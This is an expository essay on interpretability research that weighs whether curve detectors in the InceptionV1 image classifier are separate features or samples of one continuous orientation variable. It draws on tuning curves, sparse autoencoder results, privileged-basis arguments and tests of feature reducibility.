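# Curve Orientation in Vision Networks: Separate Features or One Continuous Variable?

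## Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the two ways to describe them

Curve detectors are units inside image-recognition networks that respond to curved lines and edges. Each one responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and together the detectors in a layer cover the full circle of angles. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report finding them in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. Most of what researchers know about them comes from one model, the image classifier InceptionV1.

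There are two ways to describe what the network has learned. The detectors may be separate features, one for curves at about 0 degrees, another for curves at about 45 degrees, and so on around the circle. Or the network may have one feature, curve orientation, whose value is an angle, with each detector sampling it at one point. Both descriptions rest largely on the same measurements, so it helps to know exactly what researchers measure before asking which description is right.

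### The network and its activation vectors

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network sorts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories, such as "Siberian husky". It was trained on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with a category. None of the labels referred to curves. The curve detectors formed during training as intermediate steps in telling objects apart.

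The network has 22 layers with adjustable weights. Most are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The best-known curve detectors are in a fairly early layer, mixed3b (3b for short). By that point the picture has shrunk to a grid of 28 by 28 positions, and at each position the layer puts out 480 numbers, which together form the activation vector x. One photograph therefore yields 784 activation vectors in this layer, each describing the patch of the picture around its position.

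We can treat the 480 numbers as the coordinates of a point x in a 480-dimensional space, where each neuron is one coordinate. A neuron responds to the same pattern at all 784 positions because the layer applies the same weights at each one. A direction is a weighted mix of neurons. To measure how strongly x points along a direction, we multiply each coordinate by its weight in the mix and add the results. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

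Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a rule that assigns one number to each image. They propose that a network's features correspond to directions, and often to single neurons. This definition works well for a property such as the amount of fur in an image, which one number can express. It fits curve orientation less well, because two numbers are needed, one for how clearly a curve is present and another for which way it faces.

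### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Many neurons are harder to interpret than curve detectors. Olah and colleagues describe one in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explain this by superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. A 480-dimensional space can hold only 480 exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

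In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one case, they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

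The overlap causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Suppose five directions are spread evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 along one of them also registers as cos 72°, or about 0.31, along each of its two neighbours. A later step can filter out these small false readings, and features that are rarely active are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far such results extend to real networks, but superposition has become the standard account of neurons with several unrelated meanings.

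If superposition is at work, the meaningful directions need not line up with the neurons, and somebody has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1. The decomposition is

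x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and its activation fᵢ(x) is a nonnegative number that gives the amount of that direction in x. A dictionary feature is a direction together with its activation.

The dictionary is larger than the space it describes. To save computing time, Gorton worked in mixed3b mainly with the 96 neurons that use the layer's widest filters, 5 by 5 positions across. Earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated there. She gave the autoencoder eight dictionary directions per neuron, which makes 768. With so many directions to choose from there are endless ways to write the same x as a sum, and the training objective has to favour some over others. In the common version, training minimises

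‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, the right-hand side of the decomposition above. (This form takes every dᵢ to have length 1; Gorton let the lengths vary and scaled the activations to match.) The first term punishes a poor copy of x. The second charges for every bit of activation, so a feature stays at zero unless it improves the copy by more than it costs, and a larger λ leaves less activation in total. Other sparse autoencoders drop the penalty and impose a cap: they keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. Either way, most of the dictionary is silent at any one image position.

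The autoencoder takes only activation vectors as input, with no information about curves, and a researcher decides afterwards what each direction means by looking at the pictures that activate it. But the form of the sum assumes that the natural parts of an activation vector are fixed directions, each present in an adjustable amount. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that any tool for decomposing activations amounts to a hypothesis about how the activations came about.

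### Orientation and tuning curves

The orientation of a curve is the angle to which it is turned. Take a short arc shaped like a smile. A turn of 180 degrees makes it a frown, and only a full turn of 360 degrees brings the smile back. A plain straight line is different, because half a turn already lays it on top of itself. So a curve repeats after 360 degrees and a line after 180, and a unit that responds equally to a smile and a frown treats curves as if they were lines. (An edge between a dark region and a light one behaves like the curve here, even when it is straight, since half a turn swaps the dark side with the light.)

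Orientation also has no first or last value. Curves at 350 degrees and 10 degrees are only 20 degrees apart. The possible orientations form a circle, so a faithful representation of them must also form a closed loop.

To find out which orientations a unit prefers, researchers measure its tuning curve, a graph of the unit's response against the orientation of the stimulus. The method comes from the study of animal vision. Photographs don't come labeled with the angle or radius of the curves in them, so researchers use a short program to draw an arc of known radius on a plain background. They run the image through the network, record the unit's response, rotate the arc slightly, and repeat through a full turn. A curve detector's graph has a bump at its preferred angle and shows little response elsewhere. Researchers can also vary the radius. The detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a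 radius of around 60 pixels, according to Olah and colleagues, and Gorton varied radius and orientation together.

Gorton reports responses in standard deviations of the unit's activation, which shows how unusual a strong response is. In her radial plots, the angle is the orientation of the stimulus and the distance from the centre is the response. Each bump in the ordinary graph becomes a petal, and a gap between petals marks an orientation that no unit prefers. The method works the same way for neurons and dictionary features. Olah and colleagues also rotated photographs that already activated a detector, and found that its response weakened as the detector for the next orientation became active.

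A tuning curve shows how one neuron responds as the arc turns. Recording all 480 neurons together gives a point that moves through activation space. After 360 degrees the picture is the same as at the start, so the point returns to where it began and its path forms a loop. Any network that responds the same way to the same picture will produce such a loop, whatever it has learned about curves, so the loop's existence favours neither description.

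### The two readings, in formulas

On the discrete reading, the curve family is a set of separate features, each with its own direction and its own meaning. An activation vector at a position with a curve in it is

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + (everything else)

where d₁ might mean "curve at about 0 degrees", d₂ "curve at about 45 degrees", and so on, and each aᵢ is the strength of that feature. Elhage and colleagues use a sum of this form for features in general, and the sparse autoencoder has it built in. No single number in the formula is the angle. A curve at 20 degrees appears as a good deal of d₁ with some d₂, and one reads its orientation from which features are active and by how much.

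On the continuous reading there is one feature with an angle inside it:

x = r g(θ) + (everything else)

Here θ is the orientation, r is the intensity (zero when there is no curve, large when the curve is clear), and g maps each angle to a point in activation space. As θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees, g(θ) traces a closed loop. Rotating the curve changes θ and moves x along a loop, while fading the curve lowers r and moves x straight towards zero. As written, the formula allows only one angle at each image position.

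Chris Olah worked out this form of feature in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He separates the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly, which earlier writing had confused. Linear behavior means that different features add and that a stronger instance of a feature is a scaled-up copy of a weaker one. He thinks only linearity matters much, and a loop can satisfy it. Each point on the loop then defines a ray from zero with a fixed meaning, such as "curve at exactly 31 degrees". Fel and colleagues adopt a broader version, in which x is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, or manifolds, such as a circle of orientations. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not claim that real activations satisfy it exactly.

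The two formulas can describe the same vector. Suppose activation space has two dimensions and g(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), which is a circle. A curve at 45 degrees with intensity 1 gives x = (0.71, 0.71). The discrete formula, with four directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, gives the same vector as 0.71 of the first direction plus 0.71 of the second. We therefore can't tell from this vector alone which formula to use. The formulas differ in what they treat as the basic unit and in which sets of vectors they allow, since a₁ and a₂ may vary independently, while r and θ move x only along rays from the origin through the loop. A full definition of a continuous feature needs more care than this.

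### What depends on the choice

Interpretability researchers would like an inventory of the features in a network. On the discrete reading, the curve family adds one entry for each orientation that has its own direction, while on the continuous reading it adds only one entry in all. Counting the rays doesn't settle the number, because there are infinitely many of them and, according to Olah's note, none is privileged. The same problem arises for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that each member of this family prefers a limited range of angles and that the whole set spans 360 degrees. An inventory of early vision could differ several-fold in length depending on how such families are counted.

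The two descriptions also differ on what a missing detector means. The curve neurons in mixed3b leave gaps at some orientations, and Gorton found dictionary features that fill several of them. If curve features are discrete, these are further features that the network already had, hidden in superposition. A gap that remained after a thorough search would raise the question of whether the network lacked that feature. If orientation is a continuous variable, the loop already passes through every orientation, so a gap is a range where no neuron peaks, and the new dictionary features are further samples of the same loop. Fel and colleagues take the continuous view and call the multiplicity of curve features an artefact of the tool.

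The two descriptions also give different circuit diagrams. A circuit, in the sense of Olah and colleagues, is a diagram whose nodes are features and whose lines are the weights between them. Suppose ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones. The discrete diagram has twenty nodes and a hundred lines, and in a layer with 5 by 5 filters each line stands for 25 weights. Much of that detail may be repetition. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., 2020) describes networks that learn several transformed copies of one feature, joined by symmetric weights, so one line in the diagram can be a rotated version of another. The continuous diagram has two nodes, each with an angle, and a single line, which has to represent how an early curve's influence on a later one depends on both angles. If the symmetry were perfect, only the difference between the angles would matter,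 and one rule would replace the hundred lines. Where the symmetry fails, the shorter diagram omits part of what the network does.

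## The case for separate curve features

On the discrete reading, each curve detector is a feature in its own right. The case for this view has three premises:

1. Each curve detector has its own direction in activation space.
2. Each has its own meaning, which a person can state without mentioning the other detectors.
3. Each is there in the network, whatever tool a researcher uses to look for it.

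Support for these premises comes mostly from two studies of mixed3b, one examining its neurons and the other a sparse dictionary, and from a mathematical fact about how the network treats its neurons.

### Ten neurons in mixed3b

After *Zoom In*, Nick Cammarata and others in the same group spent months studying ten curve neurons in mixed3b. They wanted a test case for a dispute about whether single neurons are meaningful. Curves were a good choice because most researchers already accepted that networks form edge detectors in their first layer, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge.

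The group claimed that curves themselves make these neurons fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. They also claimed that the neurons fire for curves of many sizes, colours and textures, have no important second function, and together cover every orientation.

Much of the detailed work was on one neuron, number 379. Its value averages about −200 before the network sets negative values to zero, so it fires in just 11% of cases across the training images. Strong responses are far rarer than weak ones. The researchers sorted images by the neuron's value. Those with the highest values contained curves at its preferred orientation, while those with weakly positive values had curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Images near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs at all, though some had curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves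 turned even further from the preferred orientation.

Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. The group had drawn a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so the rare strong responses were well represented. He used four labels: a curve near the preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees away, and no relevant curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Some images he had labeled as having no relevant curve still activated the neuron. When the group traced the response back through the layer below, they found that many of these images contained faint curves he had missed.

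The neuron's strong responses are so rare that they could matter little to the rest of the network. To check, the group weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, to get its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the total. The group attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. That may be right, but it is a large share to explain this way.

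Drawn arcs gave a clearer result, with the best driving curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the training images. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to arcs with a wide range of radii. They even responded partially to straight edges, which are arcs of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. Surprisingly, changes to an arc that a person can barely see sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth tuning curve is somewhat idealised.

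The bumps in the neurons' tuning curves were roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped). The group concluded that the family spans all orientations, although its radial plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. It explained the gaps partly by noting that another kind of neuron, the double curve detector, responds to curves at two very different orientations and helps cover the missing angles.

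Curve neurons appear in four successive layers: conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. In the first two, they also have weaker responses, called echoes, to curves turned 180 degrees from the preferred orientation, as a frown is from a smile. The ten curve neurons in mixed3b have no echoes. In mixed4a, some curve detectors are better described as object detectors. One that seems to prefer upward-facing curves actually detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

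The loss of the echoes fits well with separate features, since it leaves each neuron representing one orientation. It would also be just as useful in a network that measures a single angle, because an echo makes θ hard to tell from θ + 180 degrees.

### The detectors between the neurons

Results from the sparse autoencoder that Gorton trained on mixed3b suggest that the layer handles some orientations better than the gaps among its neurons would imply.

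She took activation vectors from ten positions in each training image. Most positions in a photograph show little of interest and produce small activations, so she chose positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. She then trained the autoencoder on this collection for about 500 passes, for a total of 5 billion activation vectors.

Gorton tested the resulting features on drawn arcs and found that some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others filled the gaps in orientation between those neurons.

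The dictionary features that match curve neurons deserve as much attention as the new detectors. The autoencoder's training objective does not favour the neuron axes, because rotating the activation space and the dictionary together would leave both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty unchanged. So when a dictionary feature behaves like a curve neuron, the match does not come from a built-in preference for neurons. This supports the premise that the detectors do not depend on the tool used to find them.

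Gorton's most detailed example is neuron 359, one of the double curve detectors. Superposition offers a natural explanation of such a neuron. Suppose the layer contains a left-curve feature with direction d_L and a right-curve feature with direction d_R, and both directions have a positive component along the neuron's axis. Then the neuron's activation is

x₃₅₉ = a_L d_L,₃₅₉ + a_R d_R,₃₅₉ + (everything else)

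which is large when either curve is present. On this account the neuron has two meanings because two features share it.

The autoencoder results mostly supported separate features. Of the three dictionary features with the largest weights on neuron 359, one responded to the left curve, one to the right, and one to both, as the neuron did. Gorton suspected that this double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double feature fell, while those of the left and right features grew. A higher penalty discourages all activation, so it would not by itself make the single features grow. They appear to have taken over the double feature's role in representing the two curves.

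Neuron 376 responds to object boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The dictionary divided it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. These two features differ in kind, whereas the two from neuron 359 differ only in angle.

This evidence all comes from a short workshop paper, which Gorton calls a very early report. She presents examples that she believes are representative but doesn't try to show this systematically. The paper gives no count of the curve features in the dictionary, and its plots show only a subset of the new ones. It also covers only one branch of the layer, because Gorton expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suits it best. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found various examples of such specialisation in later layers. Still, Gorton's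 search would have missed a curve feature spread across two branches of mixed3b.

### Why the neuron axes are special

One objection to interpreting individual neurons is that a neuron is one axis of a coordinate system, and the choice of axes is sometimes arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹, changes all the axes but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. It would therefore make little sense to ask what any one axis means.

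In InceptionV1, the choice of axes affects the result because the network applies a function called ReLU to each neuron separately, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we rotate the point by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, it moves to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call the axes along which ReLU acts a privileged basis, and they cite InceptionV1's curve neurons as features that align with one.

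The best argument for separate curve features is that the network's own computation handles the direction of neuron 379 differently from neighbouring directions. A researcher who studies that neuron is therefore not choosing arbitrarily among many equally good directions.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a formal version of this idea in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks whose layers multiply by weights, add constants and apply ReLU. They assume that at two adjacent layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) carries the first network's values before ReLU exactly onto the second's. Each neuron that the task uses in the first network must then correspond to a single neuron in the second, up to a change of scale. The map can't mix these neurons, although affine maps in general can mix neurons in any proportions.

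A neuron counts as used if its value crosses zero on the inputs for the task and the next layer gives its output some weight. The proof depends on the kink in ReLU. As a used neuron's value passes through zero, its output changes from flat to sloping, which bends the next layer's values. An affine map can't remove this bend, so the second network must have a neuron whose value crosses zero on the same inputs.

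The theorem also sets a minimum on how many neurons must match. Let m be the fewest neurons that a network of the given design can use to reach a given accuracy, and let d be the number of neurons in the layer. Then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must match. For example, if a task needs 60 of the layer's 100 neurons, at least 60% must match. Harder tasks therefore fix more of the axes. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version for networks that agree only roughly.

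Neuron 379 seems to qualify as used, since its value is above zero in 11% of cases and later units build shapes such as circles and spirals out of curves. The theorem also requires that an affine map already connects the two networks at both layers. That condition is harder to meet, and it remains an assumption for InceptionV1 and any other classifier.

Experiments give the argument some support. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers with different random starting weights or different architectures. Their neuron axes lined up better than chance, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a related test on 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model with its most similar unit in another, then repeated the comparison after a random rotation.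 The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small difference that appeared in every pair of models. Citing work by Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues, they report that the axes of vision networks come much closer than those of language models to the best alignment any rotation could achieve.

Recent work has also renewed some support for using neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of language-model layer form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Cammarata argued in 2026 that neurons and circuits are clean enough to study directly.

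The evidence is mixed. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models, led by Christian Szegedy, in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. That study examined whether people could interpret the neurons, while the matching experiments test whether the same neurons recur, so both results can be true. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches a more qualified conclusion, that the basis matters but a network doesn't need one particular basis to reach a given accuracy.

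Even if the neuron axes are special, that does not show that the network represents curve orientation with separate features. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the special status of neuron axes entirely to activation functions that act on one neuron at a time. The designers of InceptionV1 chose such a function before training, so mixed3b would have had 480 special axes whatever the network learned. If it learned a continuous circle of orientations, it would have had to express that circle along those axes too.

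De Varda and colleagues also point out that a special axis can have more than one meaning. Neuron 359 lies on a special axis, as any other neuron does, and responds to two orientations. They also give curve neurons as an example of units that act as "local readouts of a manifold". They defend the importance of neuron axes while describing the curve family in continuous terms, and the two positions are consistent.

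### How well the premises hold up

Both sides can accept that each detector has its own direction, so this fact does little to settle the question. Neurons are separate axes by definition, and on the continuous reading, every point on the loop has its own direction too.

The disagreement is over whether each detector has its own meaning. Ten neurons spread evenly around the circle would be 36 degrees apart, and neuron 379 stops firing when a curve is about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. If the others behave the same way, a curve midway between two neighbours is 18 degrees from each and activates both. A curve exactly at one neuron's preferred orientation also activates the neighbours on either side, but more weakly. The real neurons are less evenly spaced, but their responses clearly overlap, so a clear curve will usually make two or three of them fire.

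This overlap makes individual responses ambiguous. A moderate response from neuron 379 may come from a clean curve turned 25 degrees away, or from a poor curve at exactly the right angle. To tell which, we have to look at the neighbouring neurons. If one of them responds strongly, the curve is probably turned. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if it breaks into features whose meanings don't depend on the values of the others. Curve neurons fit this definition when the other feature is fur or colour, but they fit it poorly among themselves, because one neuron's response is ambiguous without the responses of the rest of the family.

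Overlap alone doesn't refute the discrete reading. Orange shades into red, yet we count them as two colours. But a defender of this reading still needs a reason to think that these ten orientations are special and the ones between them are not. Elhage and colleagues observe that cat and car look like two features, while "cat + car" looks like a mixture of them. Curves don't allow this distinction, because mixing the responses to curves at 0 and 40 degrees gives a result that resembles the response to a curve at about 20 degrees, which is as good a curve as the other two.

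The case for separate features would be stronger if separately trained networks consistently learned the same preferred angles. Curve detectors do recur across vision models, but that is weaker evidence than recurring angles would be. If one network's detectors peaked at 0, 36 and 72 degrees and another's at 18, 54 and 90, the two networks would share the circle of orientations rather than specific angles.

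Overlap also weakens the argument from superposition, which relies on features seldom occurring together. A curve and a patch of fur seldom do, but any curve between the preferred orientations of two neighbouring curve detectors activates both. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that neurons which tend to be active along with the rest of the population are harder to interpret, and suggests that the clearest neurons are those that fire alone. Curve neurons are an odd case on this account because they are inactive most of the time, but when one fires, its neighbours usually do too.

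The last premise, that the detectors don't depend on the tool, holds better for some detectors than for others. It is fairly secure for the ten neurons, because researchers can read their weights directly and *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes hand-built curve neurons that approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. It is less secure for the features that Gorton added to fill the gaps. Those features are directions in a dictionary, and ReLU doesn't act along those directions, so the best argument for the reality of the ten neurons doesn't directly support the added features.

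For neuron 359, the features in the dictionary depend on the penalty λ used in training. At Gorton's usual penalty, the dictionary contains a prominent double-curve feature, which fades at higher penalties. Her view that this feature is an artefact is reasonable, but the training objective does not determine which value of λ is correct. Preferring the result at higher penalties assumes that a proper curve feature has one orientation, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to show.

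We should expect a sparse autoencoder to find several curve features whether the network represents orientation as separate features or as one continuous variable. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* reports that when a sparse autoencoder was trained on artificial data made of doughnuts, spheres and other curved shapes, no single feature captured a whole shape.

Finally, we can't determine how many curve features there are from one dictionary. Elhage and colleagues use a definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, with curve detectors as an example. Curve detection is a feature under this definition, but that doesn't settle whether a larger network would have ten curve neurons or forty. Gorton's results for mixed3b come from a dictionary of 768 directions, which also has to cover boundaries, fur, colour contrasts and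 everything else in the branch. If the curve family is a fixed set, larger dictionaries should eventually stop yielding new members, and the preferred orientations should stay roughly the same across training runs. If orientation is continuous, a larger dictionary could keep adding detectors at closer and closer spacings.

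## What it means for orientation to be one continuous feature

The continuous reading is still inexact, because the formula x = r g(θ) + (everything else) allows the loop g to be almost any closed path. To make the reading testable, we need to say how such a feature behaves when it gets stronger or appears alongside other features. We also need a way to distinguish a single feature that varies by angle from a group of features that tend to occur together.

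### A cone over a loop

In his 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah drops the requirement, made by Elhage and colleagues, that each feature have a single direction. He keeps two properties, which he calls composition as addition and intensity as scaling. If v(A) is the vector for feature A, they amount to

v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B)

v(A at s times the intensity) = s v(A)

Neither line mentions the number of dimensions. Because intensity only scales a curve's vector r g(θ), its orientation has to lie in the direction of that vector. All the points r g(θ) together form a cone with its tip at zero and one ray for every angle. (A constant vector can shift the tip away from zero.)

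Some obvious ways of storing an angle fail this test. If a network stored cos θ along a single direction, doubling a value of 0.5 would give 1, turning a curve at 60 degrees into a curve at 0 degrees. Doubling 0.8 would give 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls features like this value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding, and suggests that they may be an exception to mathematical linearity. Storing r cos θ and r sin θ together avoids the problem, because scaling both equally leaves the angle unchanged.

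Olah and Josh Batson compared treating curve orientation as separate features with treating it as one continuous feature in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. A vision model could have one neuron whose activation is the curve's angle, or two neurons for the angle's sine and cosine. InceptionV1 does neither, but the activations of its ten curve neurons can still trace out a cone, so they don't rule out orientation being one continuous feature.

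A network can represent different features together, such as a curve and a patch of fur, by adding their vectors, and this works well when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. But addition does not let one angle-valued feature represent two angles at once. On a flat circle, curves of intensity 1 at 0 and 90 degrees add up to (1, 1), which is also the vector for a single curve at 45 degrees with an intensity of 1.41.

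There are reasons to expect that the loop isn't a flat circle. On a flat circle, the directions for nearby orientations are almost parallel, so a later unit that reads along the direction for 31 degrees would respond to a curve at 41 degrees with 98% of its full strength. Olah suspects that networks bend such loops through extra dimensions to keep nearby values apart. He warns that small components a researcher might dismiss as noise could be essential to that separation.

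Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a related reason. Each layer first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so the shape of the path limits what the next layer can compute from it directly. In their example, the path represents a number between 0 and 1. If the path is a simple arc, a weighted sum can give the number itself, and if it winds through more dimensions, weighted sums can also give the square, the cube and so on. On a flat circle, every weighted sum is a cosine wave, possibly plus a constant. Neuron 379 stays at zero for most of a full turn, which no cosine wave does, so the loop in mixed3b must bend through more than two dimensions.

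Modell and colleagues also supply the most exact definition of a continuous feature. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. For curve orientation, the values are the angles from 0 up to 360 degrees, and the distance is the shorter way round:

d(θ, θ′) = min(|θ − θ′|, 360 − |θ − θ′|)

They then assume that values and directions in activation space match up continuously and one to one. This means the directions form a shape with the same topology as the values, so a circle of values gives a closed loop that never crosses itself. The one-to-one condition would fail if a layer responded identically to a smile and a frown. Half a turn of the stimulus would then close the loop, and a full turn would trace it twice. The echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a are a weak form of this confusion between opposite orientations.

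### One feature or several that occur together

Even a perfect cone would not necessarily rule out the discrete reading. Olah accepts that we can probably describe any multidimensional feature as a set of one-dimensional features that occur together, and he offers two questions for deciding which description is more natural.

Olah tentatively suggests two ways to judge whether a loop of features is one continuous feature. The first is whether the network represents intermediate values. If a language model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature. The second is whether the loop has a natural basis, meaning a few one-dimensional features that describe it better than any others. A flat circle has none, since axes at 20 and 110 degrees work as well as axes at 0 and 90. Olah doubts that any of his definitions will last.

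Recent work has strengthened the discrete side of the argument. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from the view that all features are atomic and argues that we should be able to rebuild curved structures from them. The researchers picked eight colour-related features from a dictionary of about 131,000 and looked only at how strongly each was active, ignoring its direction. The activations still had a geometric structure, because features for related colours tend to be active together. The researchers chose the features by exploratory inspection and kept only fairly strong colours, so the result shows that atomic features can reproduce such a structure but is weaker evidence that the network uses them. Similarly, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* concludes that circular structures, such as the one for the months of the year, can emerge when a network compresses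 and reconstructs one-dimensional features.

A circle in activation space is therefore compatible with both readings, and we need a stricter test. The best-known one comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function f that assigns d numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts,

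R f + c = (a, b)

such that the probability distribution of a and b has one of two forms:

separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

In the separable case, a and b are statistically independent. The researchers give the example of latitude and longitude, which always occur together but, in their view, need not form one feature. In a mixture, b is exactly zero for a fraction w of the inputs (δ stands for a spike of probability at zero), and the two components do not overlap. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction, since a dog is normally only one breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can put it in either form.

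Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information I between the two parts of a feature, over all ways of splitting it. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part tells us about the other. The mixture index M is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band, over all directions v and offsets c. A high M suggests a mixture. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes, gives the example of a two-dimensional feature that mostly uses one direction in 60% of cases and the other in 40%, which would score around 0.60 on M. In tests by Engels and colleagues on artificial data, with ε set to 0.1, a reducible feature scored 0.64 on M and 0.37 bits on S, and an irreducible one scored 0.18 and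 2.7 bits.

### Applying the test to orientation

The simplest continuous feature is f = (cos θ, sin θ). If all orientations are equally common, the cosine and sine have zero correlation, so a simple correlation test would miss their dependence. When the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0, and when the cosine is 0, the sine must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes only shifts θ, so the same dependence appears at every rotation and the feature is not separable.

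Varying intensity complicates this slightly, because one distribution of r would turn the points r(cos θ, sin θ) into a round Gaussian cloud, whose two coordinates are independent. Orientation would then count as separable even though the network stored an angle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the positive activations of neuron 379 follow an exponential distribution, which has far more strong responses than a Gaussian would. This makes a Gaussian cloud unlikely, though one neuron's activation is only a reasonable hint about r, not a direct measurement of it.

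Whether orientation is a mixture depends on which way the curves in photographs face. If they face all directions equally often, the points are spread evenly around the circle, and the best band, which lies along the circle's edge, contains an arc of about 79 degrees. That gives M ≈ 0.22, close to the score of the irreducible test feature. If every curve faced exactly up, down, left or right, a band through two of the four points would contain half of the data, so M would be 0.5. The feature would also be separable, because on axes turned by 45 degrees the points become (±0.71, ±0.71) and the two signs are independent. If half of the curves faced those four ways and the rest were spread evenly, M would be about 0.31.

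Photographs contain many horizons, walls and tree trunks, so some clustering seems likely for straight lines. Curves may cluster less, or at other angles.

This dependence on the data is awkward because the same network could pass the test on one set of photographs and fail it on another. Rotating every test photograph by a random amount would remove any clustering and lower M without changing the weights. The scores describe how a given set of images occupies the network's representation, but we want to know how the network treats orientation.

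The scores are also poor at detecting gaps. Eight evenly spaced orientations with nothing between them would give M = 0.25, barely above the 0.22 for a full circle, and S would be 1 bit, so the feature would not count as separable either. Engels and colleagues note that their measures do not require continuity, although filling the gaps would lower M further. A feature can therefore be irreducible without being continuous, and the continuous reading requires both.

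### Why a continuous path proves little

If we slowly rotate an arc, the activation vector will move smoothly from one curve detector's preferred angle to the next, but we learn almost nothing about the code from this.

The network is a continuous function of its input. A convolution multiplies and adds, pooling takes the largest of several numbers, and ReLU has a kink but no jump. If we rotate an arc with soft edges slightly, each pixel changes slightly and so does every activation, so the activation vector traces a continuous path as the arc turns.

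A rotating arc can produce a continuous path of activations even in a network with separate curve detectors. Suppose an engineer gave a network ten such detectors, each with a response that falls steadily from 1 at its preferred angle to 0 at 45 degrees away. As the arc rotated, the ten responses would trace an unbroken loop through ten-dimensional space, and an arc between two preferred angles would land between the two corresponding points. Similarly, fading a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a car would move the activations continuously from one to the other, but that would not show that the network has a variable running from cat to car.

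Olah's question about intermediate values is therefore more informative in language than in vision. Text comes in separate words, so no smooth series of inputs connects "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". Engels and colleagues found that one language model places expressions such as "very late on Tuesday" between the two days, which the continuity of the input can't explain.

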